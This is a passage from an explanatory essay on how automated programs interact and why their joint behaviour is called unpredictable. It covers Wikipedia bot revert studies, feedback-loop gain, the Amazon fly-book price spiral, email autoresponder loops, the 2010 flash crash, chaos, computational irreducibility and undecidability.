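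A series of reverts between two bots on the same page is better evidence of a fight than reverts in both directions on different pages. Bots that disagree about a page and keep returning to it should produce such a series, while reverts on different pages may mean only that both bots did the same job for a long time.

The same point casts doubt on the first study's measures of balance. If two identical bots patrol the same redirects at the same speed, each is equally likely to find the next page that needs changing. Over many pages, they will undo about the same number of each other's edits, so their imbalance will be close to zero. We would therefore expect a balanced record from interchangeable bots as well as from evenly matched bots in conflict.

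The slow pace that Tsvetkova and colleagues observed also fits this reading. In the replication, reverts in identified fights mostly came between a minute and a day after the edit, while reverts involving redirects and links mostly came after months or years. Two bots whose reverts are typically a month apart are therefore more likely to be doing maintenance than fighting, although at least one real conflict was almost as slow.

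### Fights that did happen

That slow conflict, between Mathbot and FrescoBot, lasted from April 2010 to October 2012. Mathbot maintained 54 alphabetical lists of mathematicians and mathematical topics. Wikipedia's markup lets an editor specify a link's target separately from the text that readers see, and Mathbot always wrote both, even when they were identical. FrescoBot removed this needless repetition every month or two, and Mathbot restored the longer form at its next daily update. The bots made 41 reverts this way.

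Both forms of the link looked the same to readers, which may be why nobody noticed the conflict for over two years. The owner fixed it after someone raised it on a talk page. The two rules were incompatible from the day both bots were running. Anyone who compared them could have predicted the conflict and its timing, but would first have needed a reason to compare a list of mathematicians with a program for tidying links.

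AnomieBOT and Cyberbot II had compatible rules, but a bug brought them into conflict in July 2016. AnomieBOT repaired broken references. Cyberbot II was supposed to find references with dead web links and add links to archived copies, but a mistake in its code made it delete part of the reference instead on some pages. AnomieBOT repaired the damage, Cyberbot II damaged the reference again, and the cycle repeated. This produced 41 reverts in four days on the article about the foreign relations of the Central African Republic, and 396 across 15 pages. After several people complained, Cyberbot II's owner switched it off, fixed the bug and restarted the bot.

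Comparing what the owners intended would not have revealed the problem, because the intended rules worked well together. Someone would have had to read the program as written and think of the kind of page that triggered the mistake. The speed of the exchange made the conflict more intense than Mathbot's, but probably also easier to notice.

RussBot and Cydebot came into conflict although both worked as their owners intended. In August 2009 Wikipedia's editors decided to rename the category "Super NES games" to "Super Nintendo Entertainment System games". An administrator left an instruction for Cydebot, which moved the articles to the new category. But the new category's page still had an old redirect to the shorter name. RussBot moved articles to match such redirects, so it moved these back, and Cydebot then moved them again. RussBot's owner, who was watching the bot closely, found and removed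 the outdated redirect, then suggested a change to Cydebot's owner to keep this from happening again.

To foresee this conflict, someone would have had to know that the administrator had passed the decision to one bot but forgotten to update the page that the other bot read. Geiger and Halfaker classify the case inconsistently. They describe it among reverts that are not bot conflict, count it as a bot fight when they sort the data, and later discuss it as a conflict over procedure. By the definition above, it was a conflict for as long as it lasted, because the two bots' instructions put the articles in different categories.

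Mathbot was also in a longer dispute, in which the owners themselves disagreed. Its lists included links to redirects and to *disambiguation pages*, which help readers choose between subjects with similar names. The guidelines discourage such links, and several bots replaced them, but Mathbot restored them with each update. Mathbot's owner argued that mathematicians used the lists to organise their work and that the other bots should make an exception. The other side replied that working lists did not belong among the encyclopedia's articles. After two months and 17,500 words of debate, they agreed that Mathbot would follow the guidelines in the public lists and keep separate lists for the mathematicians elsewhere.

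### Conflicts between owners

Geiger and Halfaker classify these cases using a distinction that Hinds and Bailey drew for teams of people. *Task conflict* is about what to do, *process conflict* is about how to do it, and *relationship conflict* is about how people treat one another. If one bot owner wants to remove images that lack a proper legal justification and another wants to keep them, they have a task conflict. If both want to remove them but disagree about what counts as a proper justification, they have a process conflict. If one owner gets angry and writes a bot to undo everything the other has done, they have a relationship conflict. All three would look the same in a list of reverts.

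The distinction works well for Mathbot's lists of links, where the argument began over what the lists should contain, then turned to how to decide, and became personal for some participants. It works less well when the bots' owners agree. Geiger and Halfaker call the bug in Cyberbot II a task conflict between the bots, because one was in effect removing references and the other restoring them. They also describe Mathbot and FrescoBot as having a task conflict, though a disagreement about how to write a link could equally count as a process conflict. A scheme designed for people tends to merge two separate questions, whether two programs have incompatible rules and whether their owners disagree.

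Geiger and Halfaker think it is a mistake to study bots apart from their owners. Many Wikipedia bots, such as Addbot and Cydebot, are named after their owners, who have to answer complaints, fix faults and defend their bots in discussions. On this view, the participant in Wikipedia is the program together with a person who can change it. That helps explain why the known conflicts ended. Without someone to intervene, Mathbot and FrescoBot would presumably still be rewriting the same links, since neither program could detect that it had made the same edit before.

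In every conflict the researchers examined, other Wikipedia editors had already found and resolved the problem. This is encouraging, but it may partly reflect how researchers recognise conflicts, because a talk page discussion is good evidence of a conflict and one that nobody noticed leaves no discussion. The 962 unclassified reverts that were fairly quick and part of a series would be a sensible place to look for more conflicts.

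### How far to trust the replication

Geiger and Halfaker had reasons to want Wikipedia's handling of bots to look good. Each had contributed to Wikipedia for more than ten years, both had worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, and Halfaker had published a sharply critical review of the first study several months before the replication appeared. But an outsider would probably not have recognised a double redirect behind a list of identical hashes, and they discuss their position openly. They also published their code, their data and random samples of the reverts in each category, so a sceptic can check their labels. The first study's code and list of bots were not public.

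Edit summaries are weaker evidence because a bot's owner writes them in advance to describe what the bot should be doing. While Cyberbot II was deleting parts of references, its summaries still described the edits as rescuing them. Geiger and Halfaker knew of this problem, so they compared samples of summaries with the actual changes, checking 1% of the reverts in each large category and 100 in each smaller one. Such a sample would probably reveal a category that was mostly wrong, but it could easily miss a small group of conflicts among hundreds of thousands of routine edits.

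Both also worked mainly in English, and nearly all the fights they identified were on the English Wikipedia. The table's "None" entries for French, Portuguese and Japanese therefore probably reflect where the two were able to look more than how peaceful those editions were.

Both studies also count a revert only when a page returns to exactly the same text, so they can miss slow conflicts in busy articles. Suppose one bot changes a link in an article that people edit every week, and a second bot later changes it back. If someone has added a sentence elsewhere in the meantime, the page won't match any earlier version, and neither study will record a revert. Slow conflicts are easiest to detect on pages that people rarely edit, such as redirects and Mathbot's lists, which could make redirects look more important than they are. Geiger and Halfaker acknowledge that searching for partial reverts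 might give different proportions.

Newcomb and Mangane provide limited support from a later period. They examined edits by four bots from the first three weeks of January 2019 and found malfunctions but no conflict between bots. RonBot, for instance, wrongly put many American football players in a category for players without a stated position, and people undid a large number of those edits. AnomieBOT's small repairs often disappeared when people removed someone else's bad edits. But the sample was small, and they counted only reverts within 24 hours, so they would have seen Mathbot undo FrescoBot the next day but missed FrescoBot undoing Mathbot a month later.

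The first study left open whether the link bots' conflicts moved to Wikidata. None of these studies covered Wikidata, so answering that question requires separate evidence.

### Later statements by the first study's authors

Two of the first study's four authors, Tsvetkova and Yasseri, have since accepted much of the replication's argument. In their 2024 review *Human-machine social systems*, published in Nature Human Behaviour as *A new sociology of humans and machines*, they and their colleagues cite Geiger and Halfaker on what the reverts mean. They still describe Wikipedia's bots as more likely than people to revert each other back and forth over long periods, but they now call these encounters accidental and rarely a sign of a direct conflict of opinion. They regard most as "routine productive maintenance work" or as reflecting conflicts between the bots' owners.

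The part about owners fits the long argument over Mathbot, but not the redirects. Xqbot and Darknessbot were responding to ordinary editors who had renamed an article. These editors did not own the bots and may not have known that any bot would respond. Disagreement among people can thus lead to a series of bot edits even when the bots' owners take no part in it.

Yasseri's handbook chapter from the same year is closer to the original account. *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* attributes reverts between bots mainly to differing guidelines and instructions, and reports pairs that reverted each other for years without anyone detecting it or stepping in. The chapter does not cite the replication. It explains the slow pace by saying that bots move through Wikipedia almost at random, so how often they clash depends on how often they happen to reach the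 same page. That is plausible for bots with opposed rules, but if a pair is only keeping redirects up to date, even years of reverts involve no conflict to detect.

The older interpretation is still in use. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, cite the long-running interactions among Wikipedia's bots to illustrate how autonomous programs may develop persistent conflicts. The conflict between Mathbot and FrescoBot would support that claim better than the first study's totals do. It lasted two and a half years, neither bot's owner had intended it, and it would have continued even if people had stopped editing the pages.

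## How a few simple rules form a loop

Mathbot and FrescoBot kept rewriting the same links because each read what the other had written. This is a *feedback loop*, in which one bot's output changes another bot's input and the effect comes back to the first. Similar loops occur in shops, mail systems and stock exchanges, where the returning effect can be larger than the original.

### Loop gain

The *loop gain* is the factor by which one trip round a loop multiplies a disturbance. Suppose two shops each use a program that sets the price of a kettle based on the other shop's price, and someone mistakenly raises one price by $16. The table shows how much of the mistake comes back on each trip.

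| Loop gain | Size of the mistake after each trip | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $8, $4, $2, $1 | Settles |
| 1 | $16, $16, $16, $16 | Persists |
| 1.5 | $24, $36, $54, $81 | Runs away |

After ten trips, less than two cents of the mistake remains in the first loop, while in the third it has grown to $923.

The gain is a property of the whole loop. If the first shop's program passes on three quarters of any change in the other's price, and the second shop's program doubles any change, the gain is 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. If the second program passed on only two thirds, the gain would be 0.5. The first shop's program is the same in both cases, so its owner can't tell whether it is safe without knowing the other shop's rule.

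Mathbot and FrescoBot formed a different type of loop, in which each bot always rewrote the link in its own fixed form instead of multiplying a value. If two bots use the same form, the loop stops after one edit, but if their forms are incompatible, the page alternates between them until someone changes a rule.

### What delay adds

Many loops are meant to correct errors, but delay can make them fail. Suppose one bot measures how far a warehouse's stock is from its target and posts the figure every hour. A second bot reads the figure and orders goods, or sends some back, to remove the difference. One day the warehouse has ten crates too many. The table shows the surplus in each of the following hours, with negative numbers for a shortage.

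| Hour | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current figures, full correction | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Figures an hour old, full correction | 10 | 10 | 0 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 10 |
| Figures an hour old, half correction | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −1.25 |

With current figures, the second bot sends back ten crates, which removes the surplus. With figures an hour old, it does nothing at first because they don't yet include the surplus. It then sends back ten crates, and an hour later another ten, because the figure it reads still shows the old surplus. The stock swings between too much and too little indefinitely, although both bots work correctly. If the second bot removes only half the reported difference each time, the swings die out.

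Delay also determines how long people have to intervene. Loop gain measures growth per trip around the loop, so with the same gain, a loop that repeats once a day might take weeks to do damage, while one that repeats every few milliseconds might take less than a second.

### A book for $23,698,655.93

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at Berkeley tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print 1992 textbook. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. Eisen describes in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* how he watched the prices of the two new copies climb and worked out why. Amazon lets outside retailers set prices using programs that take other sellers' prices into account, according to The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011), and both sellers of new copies were using one.

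Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Several hours later, bordeebook set its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. If bordeebook's price at the start of a round is *b*, then profnath's becomes 0.9983*b*, and bordeebook's becomes

1.270589 × 0.9983*b* ≈ 1.2684*b*.

The loop gain is therefore about 1.268, so both prices rise by almost 27% per round. Starting from $100, bordeebook's price would be about $1,080 after ten rounds, $11,600 after twenty and $1.35 million after forty. It would pass $23 million in the 52nd round.

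Either rule is harmless if the other seller's price stays fixed. If bordeebook had kept its price at $100, profnath would have set $99.83 and left it there. If profnath had stayed at $100, bordeebook would have settled at $127.06. Two sellers with profnath's rule would have undercut each other slightly each time, and after 100 rounds a $100 book would have cost about $71. But profnath undercut its rival by so little that any seller who added more than 0.17% to profnath's price, which is not an unusual markup for a shop, would have made prices climb.

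Both rules probably made sense to the people who chose them. Eisen supposes that profnath had a copy and wanted to price it slightly below any other. Bordeebook's higher price puzzled him more, since buyers can see all the prices and would normally take the cheaper copy. His preferred explanation is that bordeebook didn't have the book. It had a long record of good customer ratings, so it could hope that someone would pay extra to buy from it. It would then have bought profnath's copy and sent that on, so its price would have had to be well above profnath's to cover the purchase.

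Nobody planned this price, but it was easy to predict. On the second day, Eisen saw bordeebook's price reach $3,536,675.57. Multiplying that figure by the loop gain eight times gives a price within $50 of the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. Either seller could have made this calculation on the first day if they had known the other's rule, but nobody could have used the two rules to predict when a person would notice the price.

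On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97, again about 1.2706 times as much. Bordeebook's rule was evidently still running, so the climb would have started again unless someone had changed profnath's rule as well as its price. A maximum price in either program would also have stopped the climb, but neither seller had one. Neither rule took account of the 15 used copies on the same page.

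### Programs that answer each other's messages

Two programs that send automatic replies can also form a loop, with messages in place of prices. Here the loop gain is the number of messages that each message leads to after passing through both programs. If Alice writes to Bob just before both go on holiday, Bob's program replies that he is away, Alice's program replies to that, and Bob's program replies again. If both programs answer every message once, the gain is exactly 1, and the replies continue one at a time until someone switches a program off.

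A loop is worse if each message causes several more, all of which do the same. Moore (2004), in *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail*, calls this "sorcerer's apprentice mode", after programmers' slang for a bug that behaves this way. If every message led to two more, a single message would become 1,024 after ten steps.

*Internet Relay Chat Protocol* (Oikarinen and Reed, 1993), the specification for the network on which Eggdrop greeted newcomers, guards against such loops by providing two kinds of text message. A program may automatically reply to an ordinary message, but never to a *notice*. Even the network's servers may not respond to a notice with an error report. Programs that post in a chat room typically send notices, so people can read their messages but other programs won't answer them. As long as everyone follows the rule, the gain is zero no matter how many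 programs are in the room.

Email needed a more elaborate solution because many automatic responders were already in use when Moore wrote the standard. An automatic reply should include a line marking it as automatic in its header, the part of a message that mail programs read. Other responders should not answer marked messages. This works like the chat network's notice, but it depends on the sender marking the reply and the recipient's program checking for the mark.

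Moore therefore adds protections that work when only one side follows the standard. A holiday responder should not send the same person the same reply more than once in several days, with seven days as the recommended default. In the example, Bob's program answers Alice's message and Alice's program answers that reply. Bob's program has already written to Alice within the past week, so it doesn't reply again, and the loop ends after two automatic messages. It doesn't restart a week later, because no message is left to answer. A reply can also have an empty return address, so that a program trying to answer it has nowhere to send its message. Each reply should normally go to only one recipient, which prevents the number of messages from multiplying.

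An advantage of these protections is that nobody has to foresee which two programs will meet and compare their rules, as someone would have had to do with Mathbot and FrescoBot. They work because replying to an automatic reply is almost never useful, so a general ban does little harm. A similar ban would be much harder to apply to pricing or trading programs, whose purpose is to react to what other traders do.

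### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies' share prices, fell about 1,000 points in roughly four and a half minutes, then regained nearly all of the loss in the next fifteen (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, *The Flash Crash*, 2016). No news about the companies could explain either movement. Staff at the CFTC and SEC, the American regulators for futures and securities, wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

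The fall began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that traders use to bet on the S&P 500 share index. The table lists the main events in New York time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A large seller's program starts selling E-Mini contracts |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-Mini's price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computers pause E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:49 | Accenture, which traded at $39.98 three minutes earlier, trades at one cent |
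| 2:50 | Accenture is back at $39.51 |
| 2:55 | The E-Mini is back at its price before the crash |

Investors were already nervous about European government debt, and the market's *liquidity*, the amount people could buy or sell without moving the price much, was shrinking. Waddell & Reed, a mutual fund company, wanted to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. According to the official report, as excerpted in Mother Jones (2010), its program was set to target a selling rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

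A rule like this is meant to keep a large sale from overwhelming the market, since the program sells more when other people trade a lot and less when they don't. But the program's own sales are part of the trading volume, and so are any further sales that they cause. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts at first. They rarely want to hold what they buy, so they began reselling to one another, which the official report compares to passing a hot potato. If one firm sells 100 contracts to a second, which sells them to a third, which sells them back to the first, the volume is 300 contracts although nobody's holdings have changed.

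The selling program could not distinguish these trades from real demand. CNN Money's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that the program responded to the rising volume with more sell orders. An economist's blog post, *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), describes the result as a loop in which selling raised the volume, which made the program sell faster.

A simple calculation shows how strong such a loop must be for the program's selling to grow without limit. Suppose that everyone else trades 10,000 contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells adds *m* contracts to that minute's volume, counting the sale itself and any reselling it causes. The program then sells 0.09*m* more contracts in the next minute than it otherwise would, so the loop gain is 0.09*m*. If nobody resells anything, *m* is 1 and the program settles at about 990 contracts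 a minute. It settles at about 1,640 if *m* is 5, and at 9,000 if *m* is 10. Its selling grows without limit only if *m* is above about 11. The calculation ignores prices, and the real market was much messier, but it suggests that the 9% rule was fairly safe unless other traders resold each contract many times.

Prices fell because there weren't enough buyers who wanted to keep the contracts. According to the report's figures in Mother Jones, longer-term investors sold a net total of more than 80,000 contracts, while others bought only about 50,000. The selling program made less than half of these sales, about 35,000 contracts before the pause. The fall then spread to shares, according to trade paper FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. *Arbitrageurs*, who profit from price differences between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares,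 which pulled share prices down by about the same 3%.

Almost all the buyers for some shares disappeared. The only remaining offers to buy were placeholders at absurd prices such as one cent, which professional dealers had posted because they were obliged to quote some price. Programs set to sell at any price then sold at one cent. Apple's shares briefly traded for almost $100,000 because the remaining offers to sell were just as absurd.

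The last drop in the E-Mini was the fastest. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the exchange, said that the price fell 12.75 points, or more than 1%, in about half a second. Several participants together sold 1,100 contracts in that time, about 1.5% of what the mutual fund company planned to sell. A safety mechanism then paused trading for five seconds to let more buyers come in. According to a letter from CME Group, which owns the exchange, trading resumed at 1,056.75 points and the price reached 1,097 within three minutes.

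Five seconds is a long time for programs that trade in milliseconds. The pause stopped the reselling and gave other traders a chance to offer to buy before the price fell again. Whether it caused the recovery is one of several disputed points.

### What caused the crash

Regulators attributed the flash crash to a nervous market and one very large, badly designed sale. Bart Chilton, a commissioner at the futures regulator, concluded in a statement on their report that there was "no one culprit". His *Crash Cart* (2010) also stresses how closely the markets were linked. The report warned that automated programs interacting with one another can quickly drain a market of liquidity, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

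The timing of the sale shows that the selling rule wasn't enough on its own to push the price down. The program sold its 75,000 contracts within 20 minutes, according to WatersTechnology. If it had sold about 35,000 before the pause, 13 minutes after it started, it must have sold the other 40,000 in about seven minutes. It was therefore selling faster than before, still without regard to price, while the price was recovering. The important difference was presumably that buyers had come back.

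Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) studied the role of high-frequency traders in the crash, using records that show which account made each trade. In the 2014 version of their paper, *The Flash Crash*, they conclude that these traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants when everyone wanted to trade. In the later journal version, they compare the day of the crash with the three days before it and find that the high-frequency traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell.

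This finding shows that the fast traders did not suddenly start to behave badly, but it is less reassuring about the market as a whole. Their rules had caused no comparable trouble on the previous three days, yet they contributed to a crash when there was also a large seller and a shortage of buyers. Similarly, profnath's rule became dangerous only when bordeebook's was running too.

In 2015 American authorities alleged that Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, had helped to cause the crash by *spoofing*, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them so that others misjudge supply or demand. Sarao's large sell orders were priced some distance above the market, so nobody was likely to accept them soon, but other programs could detect them.

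Aldrich and colleagues tested the idea using a record of every change in the E-Mini's list of open orders, accurate to the millisecond. They found an unusual surplus of distant sell orders in the hour before the crash, as the accusation implied. But across a sample of days, such surpluses had almost no relationship with later price changes. They consider it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash, and argue that neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it from his orders. They also think the regulators' original explanation fits the data.

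They also admit that their test can't rule Sarao out. Some program might have left the market because it saw those distant orders, and researchers can't see the trading programs' rules. They also can't rerun the afternoon without Sarao or the mutual fund company. Eisen could work out both booksellers' rules from a few prices because there were only two programs and each reacted to a single number. Duffy counted more than 250 trading firms and 9,000 user accounts active in the E-Mini during that hour.

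Aldrich and colleagues are also unsure that the five-second pause ended the crash. They found that reports of trades in a large fund that follows the S&P 500 began to arrive late at about the time the crash started, so some traders saw old prices presented as current. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began labelling the late reports as delayed, and prices began to recover immediately afterwards. Careful traders may have withdrawn because they no longer trusted the figures, and returned once they could tell which were old. Alternatively, the heavy trading may have caused the delays without their affecting anyone's decisions. The pause and the labelling happened so close together that their effects are hard to separate, and the researchers call their suggestion preliminary and tenuous.

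### Price jumps too fast for people

If a crash can begin and end before anyone reacts, very fast price changes might reveal loops between programs. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012) reports a search of millisecond records of many American shares from 2006 to 2011 for large price movements that lasted less than one and a half seconds. The researchers found frequent crashes shorter than 650 milliseconds and upward spikes shorter than 950 milliseconds. From these they infer that markets change abruptly from a phase in which people and machines trade together to an "all-machine phase" at timescales too short for people to react.

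The speed of these events is good evidence that people didn't steer them as they happened. It is much weaker evidence that programs were reacting to one another, because a single order can move a price just as fast. Suppose the best offers to buy a stock are for 100 shares at $50.00, 100 at $49.80 and 100 at $49.00. An order to sell 300 shares at whatever price is available will use up all three offers and lower the price by 2% almost instantly. No program has responded to any other, and a person could have placed the order. In a list of prices, this drop would look the same as one caused by a short loop between ten programs.

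Later evidence partly supports this caution. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, compared such events on the American stock market in different years and found that liquidity played a dominant role in producing them. We would expect this if most were ordinary orders meeting too few offers. But it doesn't exclude loops. Offers may have been scarce from the start, or programs may have withdrawn them in response to the price starting to move, which would be feedback.

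Distinguishing these possibilities requires records of who placed and cancelled each order, and in what sequence. Price records show that the price moved but not why, just as matching hashes on Wikipedia identify reverts without showing why the bots made them. In the E-Mini's half-second fall, the exchange did know who was trading, and Duffy's testimony attributes the sales to several participants, which rules out a single large order. It doesn't establish whether those participants were responding to one another's sales or had all decided in advance to sell at the same price.

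## What it means to call a system of bots unpredictable

Few people would have expected a textbook to cost $23 million, or a share in Accenture to trade at one cent during the flash crash. Anyone who knew the two booksellers' pricing rules could have forecast the book's price, while researchers still disagree about what caused the crash. People call both events unpredictable, but the word covers at least five different claims.

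| Claim | Definition |
|---|---|
| Unforeseen | The people responsible did not expect the result |
| Random | The same bot, in the same state and with the same input, can act differently |
| Sensitive | Tiny differences in starting point or timing grow until two runs are as different as unrelated ones |
| Hard to compute | The result follows from the rules, but no known method reaches it with much less work than running the system |
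| Undecidable | No single method gives the right answer for every system of a certain kind |

Evidence for one of these claims is often no evidence for the others.

### Unforeseen results and random bots

Whether a result was unforeseen depends on whose expectations are considered, and at what time. The owners of Mathbot and FrescoBot did not expect a conflict, but someone who had compared the two programs would have. The best evidence of what people expected is something they wrote beforehand, such as a design document, because people who already know an outcome are poor judges of how obvious it was. One could test whether a result was also unforeseeable by giving the bots' rules to someone who hasn't heard what happened and asking for a forecast. If the forecast is right, the result was foreseeable and the owners were surprised only because nobody had checked.

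Randomness is a property of the bots themselves. Most conversational agents have it because the language model gives each possible next word a probability, and the program then draws one using those probabilities. To test for randomness, a researcher resets the bot to the same state, repeats the input and compares the results. Researchers can easily do this with a program they own, but they cannot reset a stock exchange.

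Bots that act randomly can still be predictable as a group. If 10,000 bots each toss a fair coin to choose between two pages, nobody can say where a particular bot will go, but about 19 times out of 20 the first page will get between 4,900 and 5,100 of them. This prediction holds only if the bots choose independently. Randomness also doesn't make bots more powerful. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, point out that the random draws can be treated as extra input to an ordinary program. Someone who records the draws can replay the run exactly.

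Some apparent randomness comes from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 after each addition and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) examines how such rounding errors can produce unpredictable output from language models, whose arithmetic can vary between types of hardware. In such a case, a tiny difference has a visible effect without anyone drawing a random number.

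### Small differences that grow

Two very simple bots can produce *sensitive dependence*. Suppose one bot doubles a number on a message board, and another then deletes anything before the decimal point. The table shows two runs that start from almost the same number.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.200 |
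| Run B | 0.201 | 0.402 | 0.804 | 0.608 | 0.216 | 0.432 | 0.864 | 0.728 | 0.456 |
| Difference | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.064 | 0.128 | 0.256 |

After eight steps, run A is almost no help in predicting run B. In general, if two runs start a distance *d* apart and each step multiplies the distance by *g*, they are *d* × *gᵗ* apart after *t* steps, until the distance is as large as the system allows. Mathematicians call the long-run average of the logarithm of *g* the *Lyapunov exponent*. When it is positive, small differences grow.

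Better measurement helps little when differences double at each step. If the starting error is a millionth of what the forecaster can tolerate, it exceeds that limit after about 20 steps. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately adds only about ten steps.

The book prices also moved apart in dollars, but they were not sensitive in this sense. If bordeebook had started 1% higher, every later price would have been 1% higher too, so a forecast that was 1% wrong at the start would have stayed 1% wrong. In the message board example, the second bot ruins the forecast because it keeps the number small while the error grows.

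The direct test of unpredictability is to run two copies of a system from nearly identical starts. *Chaos in reason* (2026) reports such a test, in which researchers slightly disturbed a language model's internal numbers. At first both copies produced the same text, and the difference between their internal numbers even shrank. Then one copy chose a different word or part of a word, and the two texts quickly diverged. Because text changes in jumps, the researchers could not obtain a robust overall Lyapunov exponent.

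The order of messages can also matter. Li, Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Interaction Creates Dynamical AI Behavior Absent in Isolation*, sent five prewritten messages to GPT-2, a small early language model, and then sent them again in reverse order. In the reversed order, which began with a question about vaccines, the model answered all four later questions with one "Yes" and a string of "No"s, which it had not done in the original order. But reversing five messages is not a tiny change, so the example is weak evidence of sensitive dependence.

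### Two simple rules that can carry out any computation

The mathematician John Conway devised the Game of Life, which takes place on an endless grid of square cells. Each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. At every step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three are. Each cell is in effect a simple bot. A horizontal row of three living cells becomes vertical, because the two end cells die with only one living neighbour each, and the cells directly above and below the middle come alive with three. At the next step the row becomes horizontal again.

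Other patterns move, such as the *glider*, a group of five living cells that shifts one cell diagonally every four steps. Some patterns emit gliders regularly, and others destroy any that hit them. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) describes how such patterns can work like the logic gates in a computer chip, and notes Conway's proof that a suitable arrangement of them can carry out any computation.

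Collisions that do logic are easier to follow in Life Without Death, a variant where living cells never die. Griffeath and Moore (2018), in *Life Without Death is P-complete*, use patterns called ladders, which grow in straight lines. A ladder's presence stands for "true" and its absence for "false". If ladder A runs into the side of ladder B with the right timing, A stops, so A gets through only if B is absent. If A is always present, this collision computes "not B". If the "not B" ladder can then block a third ladder, the third gets through only when B is present, which computes "and". These two operations are enough to build any logic circuit.

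Rule 110 is even simpler. It applies to a single row of 0s and 1s, and all the digits are updated at the same time. A 0 becomes 1 if the digit to its right is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if the digits on both sides are 1. All other digits stay the same.

| Step | Part of the row |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0000001 |
| 1 | 0000011 |
| 2 | 0000111 |
| 3 | 0001101 |
| 4 | 0011111 |
| 5 | 0110001 |
| 6 | 1110011 |

In *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*, Cook proved the physicist Stephen Wolfram's conjecture that Rule 110 can also carry out any computation. The proof uses a machine that has a queue of Ys and Ns and a list of words that it cycles through. At each step it removes the first letter of the queue and, if that letter was Y, adds the current word to the end. With the words YN and N and the starting queue Y, the queue becomes YN, NN, N and then empty. *Self-replication and Computational Universality*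 (2025) summarises the proof as showing that some machine of this kind can carry out any computation and that Rule 110 can imitate it. In the imitation, patterns in the row stand for letters, and collisions between the patterns add and remove letters.

Cook's *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (2009) gives a recipe for turning any program into a starting row for Rule 110. The sequence 01101001101000 eventually appears if and only if the program finishes. This makes some questions about Rule 110 extremely difficult. For example, a program could search for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and stop when it finds one. Anyone who could tell whether the sequence ever appears for the matching starting row would have settled Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have worked on since 1742.

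Forecasting a particular step is much easier. A digit's value after *t* steps depends on only 2*t* + 1 digits of the starting row, and computing it takes *t*² applications of the rule. For 1,000 steps, that is a million applications, which a laptop can do in well under a second.

### When running the system is the fastest forecast

Here, a system is hard to compute if nobody can do much better than such a simulation. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, formalize this idea as *computational irreducibility*. The formal definition has to keep near-copies of the simulation from counting as shortcuts. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) explains why it's not enough to say that one can't reach step *n* without first computing all the earlier steps. A method that went through *n* − 1 slightly different steps would technically avoid the earlier ones but save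 no work.

The two bots that double and trim a number are sensitive but not hard to compute. Run B's value at step 1,000 is the last three digits of 201 × 2¹⁰⁰⁰, placed after the decimal point. Repeated squaring gives the answer, 0.576, in fewer than 20 multiplications. A blog post, *butterflies and complexity theories* (2011), points out that a chaotic formula isn't necessarily hard to compute, though many people assume it is. Life can take a lot of work to forecast even with no measurement error, since its cells are exactly alive or dead.

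Failing to find a shortcut does not prove that none exists. The usual evidence is a proof that a shortcut for one problem would give shortcuts for many others. Neary and Woods (2006), in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, proved that if many processors working at once could very quickly predict *t* steps of Rule 110, they could also very quickly solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as a power of the problem's size. These include finding the output of any logic circuit, which seems to require going through it level by level. Computer scientists therefore believe that such problems are inherently sequential, but no one has proved it. Some other complicated-looking rules have shortcuts. Griffeath and Moore mention nonlinear ones for which the time needed grows only with the logarithm of *t* or the square of that logarithm.

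### Questions that no method can always answer

A question is *undecidable* if no single procedure answers it correctly, in finite time, for every case. The best-known example is the *halting problem*, which asks whether a given program will ever finish. If a procedure could always answer this correctly, someone could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and then does the opposite, running forever if the answer is that it will finish and stopping if the answer is that it won't. The procedure would be wrong about that program, so no such procedure can exist.

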